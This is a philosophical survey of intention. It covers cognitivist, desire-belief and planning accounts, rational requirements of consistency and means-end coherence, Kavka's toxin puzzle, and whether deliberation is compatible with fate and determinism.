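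Marušić and Schwenkler use "partial" more broadly, to defend the claim that intentions are beliefs. An intention can be partial because it is weak, meaning that the person hasn't completely made up her mind. Annie, for example, intends to go to Peter's party but may end up watching Netflix. An intention can also be partial because it is incomplete, meaning that it contains conditions nobody bothers to mention. Following Ferrero, they separate the conditions a person needs to be *able* to act from those under which she would *choose* to. If Annie's intention were firmer, its full content might be that, given that the party takes place and nothing explodes nearby, she will go if Peter invites her and she doesn't have the flu. She can be sure that she will do that and still be unsure whether she will be at the party. Similarly, if Petra is worried about an airline strike, she intends to fly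 to Paris provided there is no strike. Marušić and Schwenkler point out that she won't book a hotel room she can't cancel, though she might if she intended outright to be there.

Marušić and Schwenkler treat skill and memory in the same way. On their account, a good but imperfect basketball player intends to make his free throw provided he doesn't shoot it wrongly. Bratman's cyclist, who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but suspects he will ride past it on autopilot, intends to stop provided his attention doesn't lapse. This goes too far. They hold that Petra's intention doesn't extend to circumstances in which she can't fly, so a strike wouldn't make her fail to do what she intended. By the same reasoning, the player could shoot wrongly and miss without failing to do what he intended. But shooting wrongly is how one fails to make a free throw. The copier whose tenth sheet is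 blank has failed in the same way, and both cases favour an account on which intention doesn't require a belief in success.

### Whether the belief is the intention

Even if everyone who intends to do something believes she will do it, the belief may not be the intention. Clark compares the belief to the star that a planet must orbit, which isn't the planet or any part of it. In his view, an intention similarly requires a belief, but the intention itself is a tendency, which he calls "being going to" do something. A pan of pasta can be going to boil over even if someone turns down the heat in time. A woman about to tread on a rattlesnake she hasn't seen is going to tread on it, but she doesn't intend to, because she doesn't believe she will.

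Clark points out that a guest who intends to sleep in the parlour and ends up in the attic hasn't had a *false* intention, though if he thought he would sleep in the parlour, he had a false belief. Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, replies that people would say that the guest was mistaken and that what he told his hosts was false. Schwenkler thinks they avoid calling his intention false because that would suggest he had weighed evidence badly, and he wasn't going by evidence.

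Clark's other argument uses a case from Sarah Paul. Anna thinks about her reputation and her children and decides to end her affair with V, but her passion for him is so strong that she was never going to end it. Clark says that she believes she will end the affair but doesn't intend to, so this belief isn't enough for an intention. Schwenkler replies that her belief is as weak as her intention. When someone offers her expensive tickets for a trip with V, she finds herself thinking that she isn't going to end the affair, although she has learned nothing new about V or herself. Similarly, a man who says his team will win but won't bet on it when the stakes are high doesn't strongly believe it.

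Clark insists that Anna shows no sign of uncertainty, but much depends on details the story leaves out. If she turns down the tickets and tells her sister that she will be free in June, her belief looks firm, but she also seems to intend to end the affair. If she does nothing like this, both the belief and the intention look weak. Clark needs a case in which the belief is firm and the intention is missing, and it is hard to fill in the story that way.

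Schwenkler also gives a counterexample to Clark's view that bears directly on the efficacy requirement, and he credits the example to Marshall Bierson. A woman has decided to go to the beach, but doesn't know that the only bridge has long been closed for repairs. She surely intends to go, but she isn't *going to* go, because she can't. If an intention were a tendency of Clark's kind, she would only think she intended to go, just as the power reading implies that a woman who hasn't heard that the park is closed doesn't really intend to picnic there.

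Clark can say that she was headed in that direction, and afterwards she will say "I was going to go to the beach, but the bridge was closed". Schwenkler answers that this works only in retrospect. Someone who knows that morning that the bridge is closed can't say "she is going to go to the beach", only that she intends to or thinks she will. Saying that she *would* be going if the bridge were open doesn't help, since that could also be true of someone who had heard about the closure and dropped the plan. The bridge case is a good reason to prefer the belief reading, on which a person must think she has the power to do what she intends but may be wrong.

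### A desire with a belief

Davidson's 1963 theory had no separate state of intention. Saying that a woman bought bread with the intention of making sandwiches redescribed her buying it, in light of her wanting sandwiches and believing that bread would help. He later gave up this view because people can intend to do something before they have done anything about it, as when someone intends to review a book he hasn't yet opened.

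Sinhababu's version covers such cases. Applied to the picnic, it says that a woman intends that there be a picnic if she meets three conditions:

1. She desires that there be a picnic.
2. She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the picnic more likely. For example, she believes that Saturday morning will come and that carrying a basket to the park would help.
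3. If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, this desire and belief would cause her to begin behaving in that way, without any further practical reasoning.

Under these conditions, her intention is the desire itself. Sinhababu offers this as an account of human intentions, and allows that other possible creatures might have intentions that are made up differently. *Intentions in tension* (Tolvanen 2019) defends the account against several older objections but criticises the phrase "if she came to believe" in the third condition.

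The efficacy requirement follows from how desires motivate. According to Sinhababu, the motivational force behind a behaviour is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the person thinks the behaviour would raise the chance of satisfying it. Suppose the woman's desire for a picnic has a strength of 10, and she thinks buying bread would raise the chance of one from 20 to 70 per cent. The force behind buying bread is 10 × 0.5 = 5. Her desire for sunshine might have a strength of 100, but if she thinks nothing she does would change the chance of it, the force is 100 × 0 = 0. No action follows, so the third condition fails and she has no intention. The force is small but positive for a man who thinks dancing makes rain slightly more likely, and for the basketball player at the halfway line. Núñez reached the same weak limit by a different argument.

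Sinhababu's second condition concerns the effects of the *behaviour*, whereas the efficacy requirement usually concerns the effects of the *intention*. The difference rarely matters, because people assume that if they intend to carry a basket, they will carry it. But Bridget believes that bouncing would save her and that intending to bounce would almost certainly stop her from bouncing. If she does intend to bounce, as Sinhababu says, then a person can intend to do something that she thinks her intention is very likely to prevent.

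Bratman's main objection to theories of this kind is that a desire, however strong, doesn't settle what to do. Bratman might want above all to go to Tanner library at noon and still be wondering whether to take the afternoon off for a concert. If he *intended* to go to the library, he would have stopped wondering. Sinhababu replies by dividing the settledness of intention into two parts. One is that people don't keep reconsidering what they have decided. He thinks this needs little explanation, since people don't keep reconsidering their beliefs either unless something prompts them to. Michael Ridge had earlier explained it by adding a desire not to deliberate further. Sinhababu objects that desires direct attention to their objects, so someone with this desire would keep watching herself for signs of second thoughts.

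An intention also keeps people from forming conflicting ones. Sinhababu explains this by their beliefs about what they will do. A woman who wants a picnic thinks about how it will come about, notices that she intends to go to the park and usually does what she intends, and infers that she will be there. She then makes no plans to be elsewhere, for the same reason that a man who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then. The belief is enough on its own. Sinhababu imagines Mike, who at eight in the morning has no wish to go to the library but won't make other plans for noon, because he believes he will form an intention to go then and will act on it.

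According to Sinhababu, this also explains why some intentions give way easily. Tanya changes her mind between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar, and her belief about which she will order changes each time. Susie has decided to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead with her. But seeing him makes her desire for him much stronger than thinking about him did, and she reconsiders without learning anything new.

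If Sinhababu is right about the source of exclusion, it should weaken as people become less sure they will succeed, and it often does. The academic who applied for a fellowship and a professorship believed she would get neither, so nothing stopped her from pursuing both. But on his conditions she *intends* to get each, since she wants each and thinks applying makes it more likely. His account therefore doesn't distinguish aiming from intending. It also has difficulty explaining why people rule out alternatives despite their doubts, as Núñez might when he turns down every other invitation for an evening with friends who may well cancel.

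### A state that controls conduct

Bratman and Mele avoid these difficulties by identifying an intention by what it does. In Mele's definition, which Tolvanen quotes, an intention starts and sustains intentional action, guides and monitors behaviour, coordinates a person's activities with one another and with other people's, and can prompt and end practical reasoning. None of this requires the person to believe she will succeed. The forgetful cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop because he has settled on stopping and arranged his afternoon around it, whatever he thinks of his chances.

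Ties are some evidence that intention is distinct from desire. Suppose a cyclist can stop at either of two bookshops and likes them equally. He can decide on the first and will then plan his route past it, although he wants to visit it no more than before. Davidson's later theory holds that an intention is a judgement that an action is better than the alternatives. Bratman used cases like this against it, since the cyclist makes no such judgement. Sinhababu can say that a slight fluctuation in the cyclist's desires tipped him towards one shop. That explains the choice, but it is less clear why he keeps to it when the fluctuation passes, unless believing that he will go there is enough to make him do so.

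On this third account, intention is tied to the power to bring about what one intends, because a state that controls conduct needs some conduct to control. As Núñez pointed out, an intention to bring about sunshine would have no conduct to guide. But people can have dispositions that they never get a chance to exercise, so Núñez needs a further premise to show that nobody could have such an intention.

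### Intending what one believes to be impossible

People can certainly intend to do something impossible, such as squaring the circle (Schwenkler's example), if they don't know it is impossible. It is less clear whether someone can intend to do what she believes is impossible. Tolvanen notes that accounts of intention usually require at least that she not believe it is impossible. Kirk Ludwig, however, has argued that a person can intend to do something she believes she has no chance of achieving.

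Suppose doctors have convinced a man that his hand is completely paralysed. They ask him to clench his fist anyway so they can record the signals in his nerves, and he does his best. If he intends to clench his fist, the case is a problem for cognitivism, because he believes he won't. It is also a problem for the desire-belief account, because he thinks nothing he does would make a clenched fist more likely. Only the account on which intention is a distinct state could easily accommodate the case.

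But it is at least as natural to say that he intends to produce the signals, or to do what the doctors want, and he believes that he can do both. He also doesn't treat a clenched fist as something he is going to bring about. If someone offered him a cup, he wouldn't plan to grip it with that hand. His state lacks much of the role that Bratman and Mele describe, so the case gives their account little advantage. Reid said something similar of his stroke patient, who wills only to test whether he can speak.

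Marušić and Schwenkler explain why believing that something is impossible differs from believing that it is difficult. A woman who learns that giving up smoking is hard can strengthen her resolve or avoid temptation, and still believe that she will do it. On their view, that belief is her intention. If she learns that giving up is impossible, more effort won't help, so she ought to weaken or give up the belief. People don't always do what they ought to, however. Sinhababu describes a man called Tim, who intends to be at the cinema from six to eight and also at a restaurant at seven. Tim has contradictory beliefs about his evening, which is unusual but possible.

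A person can also intend something that her own beliefs imply is impossible. A woman knows that her corner shop closes on Sundays. One Sunday she runs out of milk, decides to buy some there, and sets off. It would be strange to deny that she intends to buy milk at the shop, although she believes that it is closed and that nobody can buy milk at a closed shop. She just hasn't connected these beliefs with her plan, and she will go home when she remembers what day it is. All three accounts can allow this, because people can fail to use what they know. The case counts against a strict belief reading, on which nobody can intend what she believes to be impossible, and favours the rational reading, on which she has the intention but shouldn't.

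## What rationality requires of intentions and not of desires

A woman wants to spend tonight at her brother's birthday party in Edinburgh, and she also wants to spend it at an old friend's concert in London. She knows she can't do both, but there is nothing wrong with wanting both. If she *intended* to do both, however, she would be making a mistake, and anyone could see this without knowing how good the party or the concert would be.

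On the rational reading of the efficacy requirement, it is a mistake to intend something you believe you can't influence. The mistake is like that of a shopper who sets off to buy milk on a Sunday although she knows the shop is closed that day. Whether this reading is right depends on what rationality requires of intentions and why it doesn't require the same of desires.

### Plans that fit together

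Bratman's theory of planning includes four requirements:

- *Consistency among intentions.* A person should be able to put all her intentions together into one plan that could be realised as a whole.
- *Consistency with belief.* It should be possible to realise that plan while her beliefs are true.
- *Means-end coherence.* If she intends an end and believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, she should intend the means.
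- *Stability.* She should not keep reopening questions that she has settled.

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls the first two requirements weak and strong consistency. If the party and the concert both start at eight, intending to be at the start of each violates weak consistency, since nobody can be in two places at once. If the party is at six and the concert at nine, the two intentions are weakly consistent, but they violate strong consistency because she believes the journey takes more than four hours.

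Bratman explains these requirements by how people use plans. Settling things in advance lets a person pursue complicated projects and lets other people rely on her. It also lets her decide calmly what to do in situations where she will have no time to think, or will think badly. A plan is useful in these ways only if she can carry out all of it in the world as she believes it to be. If the woman tells both her brother and her friend to expect her, one of them will save a seat that she won't use.

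Desires don't need to fit together, because people don't coordinate their lives by acting on all of them. Bratman can want to play basketball and to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, and then decide between them. A desire that someone doesn't act on may even be useful. If the woman chooses Edinburgh and the railway cancels her train, it helps that she still wants to hear her friend sing.

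Rationality also requires intentions, unlike desires, to be stable over time. A person can want tea at four o'clock and coffee at five past without any fault. But if she decided to go to Edinburgh, then to London, then to Edinburgh again, having learned nothing new, she might never make either trip. John Broome, a philosopher who has tried to state the requirements of rationality exactly, also thinks that rationality requires intentions to persist, though *Diachronic Requirements on Practical Commitments* (del Corral, 2015) questions some of his assumptions about requirements over time. The stability requirement can't be as strict as the consistency requirement because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who resists reconsidering may become insensitive to moral reasons that have changed.

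It isn't obvious that any of these requirements rules out an intention that it be sunny. Suppose the forecast gives an even chance of sun. The picnicker's intention that Saturday be sunny is then consistent with her beliefs, unless realising a plan means *carrying it out*, in Ferrero's sense that the goal must come about through the intention. In that case the two conflict, because she is sure that her intention won't make it sunny. Bratman's rationale gives some support to this stricter interpretation, since an intention that nothing she does could advance wouldn't help her coordinate anything. But a defender of the rational reading has to add the stricter interpretation, because ordinary consistency doesn't rule the intention out.

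### Two targets and one prize

Bratman uses a video game example, which he builds up in three steps, to test the consistency requirement. In the first version, a player guides a missile towards a target. He is skilled, but the game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed. He does hit the target, in just the way he was trying to, so he seems to hit it intentionally.

In the second version he is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 intentionally, even though he misses target 2.

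In the third version the two games are linked, and he knows it. He will win a prize for hitting either target, but he cannot hit both, because the machines shut down if both are about to be hit. He still thinks he is more likely to win a prize if he tries for both, so he does, and he hits target 1.

Bratman uses this last version against what he calls the Simple View, on which a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do it:

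1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. He was trying just as hard, with the same skill and the same doubts, to hit target 2, so he intended to hit that too.
4. He knew that he couldn't hit both, so having these two intentions would make him irrational.
5. But he isn't irrational, since shooting at both was a sensible way to try for the prize.
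6. So the Simple View is false.

If Bratman is right, the player *aims* at each target without intending to hit either. He may intend to try for each, or just to hit one of the two. The academic who applied for two posts was in a similar position, but a committee decided her outcome. In the game, the outcome depends on the player's own skill, so the difference between aiming and intending isn't only a matter of whether other people have the final say.

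Bratman argues that intentions guide present behaviour and also limit what else a person can intend. This is his answer to the possible objection that trying to hit a target is the best sign there could be of intending to hit it. If the player intended to hit target 1, he would have to rule out whatever he thought would prevent this, including hitting target 2. He does not rule out hitting target 2, though each hand follows its own target as closely as if he did.

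A defender of the Simple View could say instead that the player intentionally hit *one of the two* targets, but not target 1 in particular, and that he could consistently have intended this. That would be right if he had one gun and only enough skill to fire in the general direction of both targets, and happened to hit target 1. In Bratman's game, however, the player guides his attempt to hit target 1 by looking at it, and he stops because he sees that he has hit *that* target. This seems to be enough for him to have hit it intentionally.

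Another reply accepts that the player intends to hit both targets and says that he has good reason to, because it gives him the best chance of a prize. McCann thinks other considerations can outweigh the requirement of consistency. Bratman answers that the player only needs to *try* for each target, so he doesn't need to break the requirement. This answer won't satisfy anyone who thinks that trying to do something implies intending to do it.

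Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, suggests a different rule for such people. A person may intend two conflicting goals, but not if she believes that intending one would prevent her from achieving the other. The player doesn't break this rule, because he is so unsure of his aim that he doesn't think intending to hit target 2 would make him miss target 1. He would break it if target 2 were easy and he believed that intending to hit it would guarantee that he did, because he would then be sabotaging his attempt on target 1.

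The woman with two invitations breaks Núñez's rule, because she believes that if she intends to go to London, she will go there and miss the party. Núñez claims only that people who reject Bratman's rule could accept his, not that his should replace it. His rule conflicts with Bratman's view that if it is rational to intend each of two things, it should not be irrational to intend both together, since the point of intentions is to combine into larger plans. On Núñez's rule, the player may intend to hit target 1 and also intend to hit target 2, but it would be absurd for him to intend to hit both.

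Bratman uses the same principle against an attempt to explain the consistency requirement by belief. Cognitivists such as Grice can say that intentions have to be consistent because beliefs do. To allow for intentions whose success is in doubt, they might require only a belief that success is more likely than not. But suppose a man thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of finishing a report today and an independent 60 per cent chance of mending his bicycle. His chance of doing both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. On this view he could rationally intend each but not both, so the weakened belief would not explain how intentions combine into plans.

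Bratman and those who think the player intends to hit each target disagree about what to call his state, but they can agree on how he should act. He may pursue both targets as long as he leaves the result open, but he must choose between them once he thinks he can decide which one he will hit. Aims therefore become subject to something like the requirement on intentions when the person believes that her intending would be effective. Desires are never subject to it, because the woman's desire to be in London does not by itself keep her from Edinburgh.

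### Means that will come about anyway

Means-end coherence seems simple at first. If a man intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and believes that he must buy a ticket, he should intend to buy one. But people don't have to intend *everything* they believe necessary to their ends. In the version that Núñez quotes from a book of 2013, Broome's "Instrumental Requirement" has three conditions. Rationality requires that if, at a particular time,

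1. a person intends an end, and
2. she believes that without a certain means the end would not come about, *because* the means was missing, and
3. she believes that unless she herself intends the means at that time, it would not come about, *because* she didn't intend it,

then she intends the means at that time.

Broome illustrates the third condition with the traveller to Venice, who must be awake at six to catch his flight. His neighbour's donkey brays at six every morning and always wakes him. He believes he has to wake at six, but not that he has to intend to, and he is rational even if he gives it no thought. If the neighbour sells the donkey, the traveller will have to intend to wake up, and set an alarm.

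Broome uses a case from Frances Kamm to show that the third condition is needed even when the necessary means is an action, which waking up isn't. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with morphine, and believes that the necessary dose will kill him. She also intends to admit a new patient, but there will be a free bed only if she kills somebody. She believes that she will do so anyway, as a side effect of relieving pain, so she can be rational without intending to kill anyone, though she may be open to moral criticism.

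The second condition excludes mere side effects of pursuing an end. Bratman describes a runner who intends to run a marathon and knows it will wear down his shoes. He can't run it without wearing them down, but the wear doesn't help him run. Nor does he look for ways to wear them down, as he would look for a way to get to the start by nine.

The third condition also explains why nobody has to intend good weather. Suppose the woman believes that the picnic she intends to have can't happen without sunshine. Without the third condition, she would have to intend that it be sunny. But she doesn't believe that the sunshine depends on her intending it, so she need only hope for it or make other plans in case it rains.

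Broome calls a means "up to you" if it would not come about without your intending it. His condition requires the intention to be necessary, whereas the settle condition requires it to be sufficient. For example, the man expecting a parcel tonight can intend to stay in, but rationality doesn't require him to, because he will be at home in any case.

The requirement also applies only if the person believes that she needs to intend the means *now*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a new student who intends to earn a doctorate and knows that she will eventually have to intend to hand in the final paperwork. She need not intend it yet if she trusts herself to do so when the time comes. With all these qualifications, as Joseph Raz has noted, people may have very few opportunities to be incoherent about means, since a person who intends an end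 can nearly always put off intending the means until tomorrow.

### A million dollars for an intention

People usually form an intention to do something because they see some point in *doing* it. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) asks what would happen if the only point were in having the intention. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she has that intention. The money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she is free to change her mind and keep the money without drinking.

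The possible outcomes are as follows.

| | She drinks | She doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| **She intends to at midnight** | A million dollars and a day's illness | A million dollars |
| **She doesn't intend to at midnight** | A day's illness | Nothing gained or lost |

The best outcome for her is to intend tonight to drink the toxin and then not drink it tomorrow, because the intention benefits her whether or not she drinks, and drinking makes her worse off whatever she intended. But she can't plan for that outcome. If at midnight she is planning to change her mind in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink the toxin, and at most, as Kavka puts it, she intends to intend to.

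The contract forbids her from giving herself a reason to drink by arranging to be killed, or to lose her fortune to a political party she dislikes, if she doesn't. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention. So at midnight she tells herself "I will drink that toxin", but saying this doesn't seem to help her form the intention.

Kavka explains that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink, because drinking won't affect whether she gets or keeps the money. If intentions were inner performances or orders people give themselves, she could watch the clock and produce one at midnight. Kavka compares intention to belief, which depends on evidence. She could not have earned the money either if the billionaire had offered it for believing that the moon is made of cheese.

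She is able to drink the toxin, and would gladly do so if she had to drink it to get the money, so lack of power isn't what stops her from deciding to. Meeting the efficacy requirement may therefore be necessary for deciding on something, but it isn't sufficient. A man who misread the contract and thought he had to drink would easily decide to do so, the scanner would detect his intention, and he would get the money. He is no more capable of drinking than she is, but he thinks he has a reason to drink.

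The puzzle also does not separate intentions from desires. If the billionaire had paid people to crave the toxin, they would have found that just as hard. The case does show that a decision is less like raising an arm, which anyone can do for a reward, than calling it an "act" of forming an intention suggests.

Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, would say that the money is a reason to *want* to have the intention, and to cause oneself to have it if one can, but not a reason to intend. This fits the story well, since the woman badly wants to intend to drink and would pay the hypnotist if the contract allowed it. It also fits Marušić and Schwenkler's view that an intention must rest on what is good about the action, not on the advantages of having the intention.

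The requirement that intentions be consistent with beliefs gives a partly different explanation. The woman expects to have no reason to drink by tomorrow afternoon, and to act sensibly, so she believes she won't drink. An intention to drink would conflict with that belief. But this explanation works only if she expects to reconsider. If she knew she was stubborn and always did what she had decided, she could believe an intention to drink would lead her to drink. She would still have no reason to decide to drink, so Kavka's explanation covers more cases.

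David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to drink the toxin. On his view, a person who has adopted a plan should carry it out if doing so will leave her better off than if she had never adopted it, even if some other act would now be better for her. If the woman drinks, she ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither. She can see this at midnight, so she can sincerely intend to drink, and the next day she should keep to her plan. Gauthier's test still allows people to abandon plans that go wrong. If she learned in the morning that the toxin was deadly, she should not drink it, because carrying out the plan would leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it.

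Bratman objected that by the afternoon she can no longer influence whether she gets the money. She can only decide whether to be ill. How she would have fared without the plan is a fact about the past, which she can't change, and nobody deliberates about the past. This seems right about the toxin. Gauthier could reply that people who reason as he recommends get the million, unlike those who reason as Bratman recommends. But someone hypnotised into intending to drink would get it too, and that wouldn't make drinking sensible.

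Gauthier was mainly interested in cases that involve other people, and his view is more attractive there. If a farmer promises to help with his neighbour's harvest next week in return for help with his own today, he may have nothing to gain next week by keeping his word. Most of us think he should keep it anyway, but we can explain this by pointing out that he made a promise to his neighbour, who relied on him, whereas the woman with the toxin has promised nobody. Kavka allows that she might succeed in forming the intention to drink if she were one of those "strange people" who take pride in never breaking a promise to themselves, because then she would still have a reason to drink in the afternoon.

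The requirement of stability is probably too weak to support Gauthier. If people should never reconsider without new information, the woman should go ahead and drink, because she has learned nothing unexpected by the time the money arrives. But sticking to decisions is useful because thinking again often takes too much time or effort, or happens in circumstances that tempt people to think badly. On the afternoon in question, thinking again would take the woman a few seconds and save her a day of pain. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, used a mathematical model to find the best course of action in Kavka's story, and judged the resulting action to be irrational.

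### Whether the requirements bind

The woman who intends to be in two cities is irrational, but her irrationality may not give her a *reason* to change her mind. Broome (2005) points out in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* that requirements come from many sources. Convention, for example, requires people to shake hands with the right hand, and someone who offers the left breaks that requirement even if he had no reason to follow it. Broome calls the requirements from a source normative if a person necessarily has a reason to do whatever they require.

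If means-end coherence is normative in this sense, it seems to produce reasons out of nothing. Consider a dictator who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Nobody thinks that he has acquired a reason to intend a murder just by intending to stay in power. On Broome's reconstruction, Raz uses this problem to argue that the requirements are not normative:

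1. Rationality requires that a person intend the means *if* she intends the end and believes the means necessary.
2. If the requirement is normative, she has a reason to make this whole conditional true.
3. So if she does intend the end and does believe the means necessary, she has a reason to intend the means.
4. But adopting an end can't give her such a reason.
5. So the requirement isn't normative.

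Broome rejects the third step. The dictator can satisfy the requirement by giving up his intention to stay in power, so a reason to satisfy it need not be a reason to intend the murder. Raz had argued that a reason to do one thing or another is a reason to do each of them. Broome answers with the example of a man who has good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and who could do so by eating the lunch in front of him or by killing himself. The man has a reason to do one or the other, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to kill himself.

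That example seems decisive against Raz's step, but it doesn't show that the requirements *are* normative. Broome says he once assumed they were, without grounds, and no longer takes a side. Broome (2007) found no satisfactory argument that people have reason to do what rationality requires.

Raz also thinks that people have reason to be rational agents, because of what they can achieve if they are. Rational agents generally intend the means to their ends, but it doesn't follow that they have a reason to do so on each occasion. Similarly, it may be good for a man to be punctual in general, even if he loses nothing by being late for a bus that is also late.

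Niko Kolodny has argued that there may be nothing wrong with incoherence as such. He suggests that whenever a person is incoherent, at least one of her attitudes is flawed in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument of this kind. Suppose a man intends to run a marathon and believes that he will manage it only if he intends to train, but he does not intend to train. His evidence then shows that he won't run the marathon, so there is no point in intending to. Intending to run it also has some drawback, such as taking up attention. He therefore has a reason to drop either his intention or his refusal to train, and we can explain this without any requirement of coherence.

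The argument works only if he knows that he doesn't intend to train, and people sometimes don't notice that they lack an intention. It also doesn't explain why he seems to put *something* right even when he becomes coherent in a bad way. If he talks himself into believing that nobody needs to train for a marathon, his attitudes fit together again, although he has lost a belief he ought to have kept.

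Kolodny explains this appearance by people's beliefs about their own reasons. Telling a man that he is being irrational draws his attention to what he already believes he has reason to do. Coherence then *seems* to require something of him, but the force comes from those beliefs, which may be false. The encyclopedia describes a case that poses a problem for this account. A woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she must poison the office coffee to do it, but she doesn't yet intend to poison it. She knows that she ought to give up the murder, but she decides to poison the coffee instead. She has gone against her reasons and her own view of them, but she is no longer incoherent about means and ends. It is hard to see how Kolodny could explain what she got right, though getting it right may have no value.

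Bratman at first defended his requirements on the ground that people who follow them will generally get more of what they rationally want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this defence faces a dilemma. If the usefulness of the general practice gives a person a reason to follow it each time, her intentions will produce new reasons after all, and the problem of the dictator may come back. If it doesn't, Bratman has shown only that it is useful to have habits that sometimes lead people to reason badly.

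He later adopted Broome's view that the requirements apply to combinations of attitudes, and added a different reason for following them. He thinks people have a reason to govern their own lives, whatever else they want, and that coherence is part of governing oneself. The man who intends to run a marathon and refuses to do what he thinks it takes isn't directing his own conduct, because he has no settled position on the marathon. This reason applies on each occasion, whereas the value of being generally rational may not. But other reasons could outweigh it, so it doesn't fully explain why incoherence always seems to be a mistake.

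None of these views implies that desires should be consistent. The woman who wants to be in both cities governs herself well if she chooses Edinburgh and goes. Kolodny's argument doesn't apply to her desire for London either. An intention is worth having mainly for what it leads her to do, so there is no point in intending to go to London once she knows she won't be there. But she may still want to hear her friend sing there, and that desire was never just a means of getting her to London.

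## Deciding when the outcome may already be fixed

A woman falls ill and wonders whether to call a doctor. A friend who believes in fate tells her not to bother. If she is fated to recover, he says, she will recover whether or not she calls, and if she is fated not to recover, she won't, whether or not she calls. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling. Ancient philosophers called this the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero discusses it in *On Fate* (printed in Latin and English by Logic Museum) and notes that it can be made without the word "fate", starting instead from the claim that "You will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

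If the argument were sound, then however much she wanted to recover, she would have nothing to decide, just as she can want sunshine for a picnic but can't decide whether it will be sunny.

Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC who thought that everything happens by fate, replied that some fated events depend on others. Even if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, he must still sleep with a woman to have him. Likewise, even if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. In the same way, the woman may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, in which case the call is fated too.

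The friend's mistake is in the phrase "whether or not". If the woman is going to recover, her recovery will follow whatever she actually does. But the call is pointless only if she *would* recover without it, and that doesn't follow from the fact that she will recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who makes the same mistake without mentioning fate. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass.

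Chrysippus allowed that some fated events don't depend on anything the person does. His example is Socrates, who will die on a certain day whatever he does. If Socrates knew this, he could wish to live longer but couldn't sensibly decide to. On Chrysippus's view, then, the woman's decision has a point even if her recovery is already fixed, as long as she recovers through what she decides.

Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, also thought the Idle Argument careless, but he had a better argument against them. He said that if everything has earlier causes, all events belong to one woven web and happen by necessity, so nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, he argued, so not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had compared a person to a roller, which needs a push to start but keeps rolling because of its own nature. Similarly, something a person sees may prompt her to agree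 or to act, but how she responds comes from her and is in her power. Carneades would not have been satisfied, since the person's nature has earlier causes too.

### What a deliberator takes for granted

Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature make every later event inevitable, including everything people do. The sick woman may believe this and also believe that a doctor would help, yet wonder how she can deliberate about calling one if causes beyond her control have already fixed whether she will. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, Dana Nelkin says there is rare agreement in debates about free will that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom. Philosophers disagree about what that belief is.

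Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, imagines a hiker who comes to a fork and stops to think about which path to take. If a companion asks, the hiker will say that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that as far as he can tell it is entirely up to him. Kapitan thinks that this involves two presumptions about each path:

- *Efficacy.* He would take the path if and only if he chose to.
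- *Contingency.* Nothing he believes implies that he will take it, or that he won't.

Someone can believe that a choice would be effective even when the outcome isn't an open question for them. Nadia walks into an ice cream shop and believes that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste and knows that it gives her a horrible rash, and she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it, so whether she will eat it isn't an open question for her.

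Richard Taylor, Hector-Neri Castañeda and Peter van Inwagen think that the hiker must hold the stronger belief that nothing has yet determined which path he will take. If they are right, a determinist contradicts himself whenever he deliberates, and van Inwagen concludes that anyone who rejects free will is condemned to "perpetual logical inconsistency". Kapitan answers that a determinist believes that *something* has fixed his choice, but doesn't believe that he is determined to take the left path, or that he is determined to take the right one. To deliberate, he only has to lack those two beliefs about the paths, and doesn't also have to believe that his choice is undetermined.

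*On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso 2020) includes an example from Caruso's own experience as evidence. One morning he deliberated about what to wear, considering the weather and whom he might see, and believed throughout that causes beyond his control determined his choice. An opponent can say that he was being inconsistent, but needs an argument to show it.

Van Inwagen describes a man in a room with two doors who believes that one of them is locked but has no idea which. As far as he knows, he may leave by either. Yet he can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Nelkin points out that he can still deliberate about which handle to jiggle. A determinist seems to be in the same position all the time, since he thinks all his options but one are closed and doesn't know which is open.

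Derk Pereboom replies that the man in the room lacks a belief in the efficacy of his deliberation. To deliberate rationally between two acts, a person must believe that if she judged either of them best, she would normally do it on the basis of that judgement. The man can't believe this about both doors, because a locked door would stop him whatever he decided. But the hiker can believe it about both paths, even if he is a determinist, because he thinks that whatever determines his route does so through his deliberation. Pereboom also requires a kind of openness, in which the person is uncertain whether she will do the act and doesn't believe that doing it conflicts with anything she treats as settled. David Widerker objects in *Pereboom's defense of deliberation-compatibilism* (2019) that Pereboom still hasn't explained why deliberation is irrational in some of these cases and not in others.

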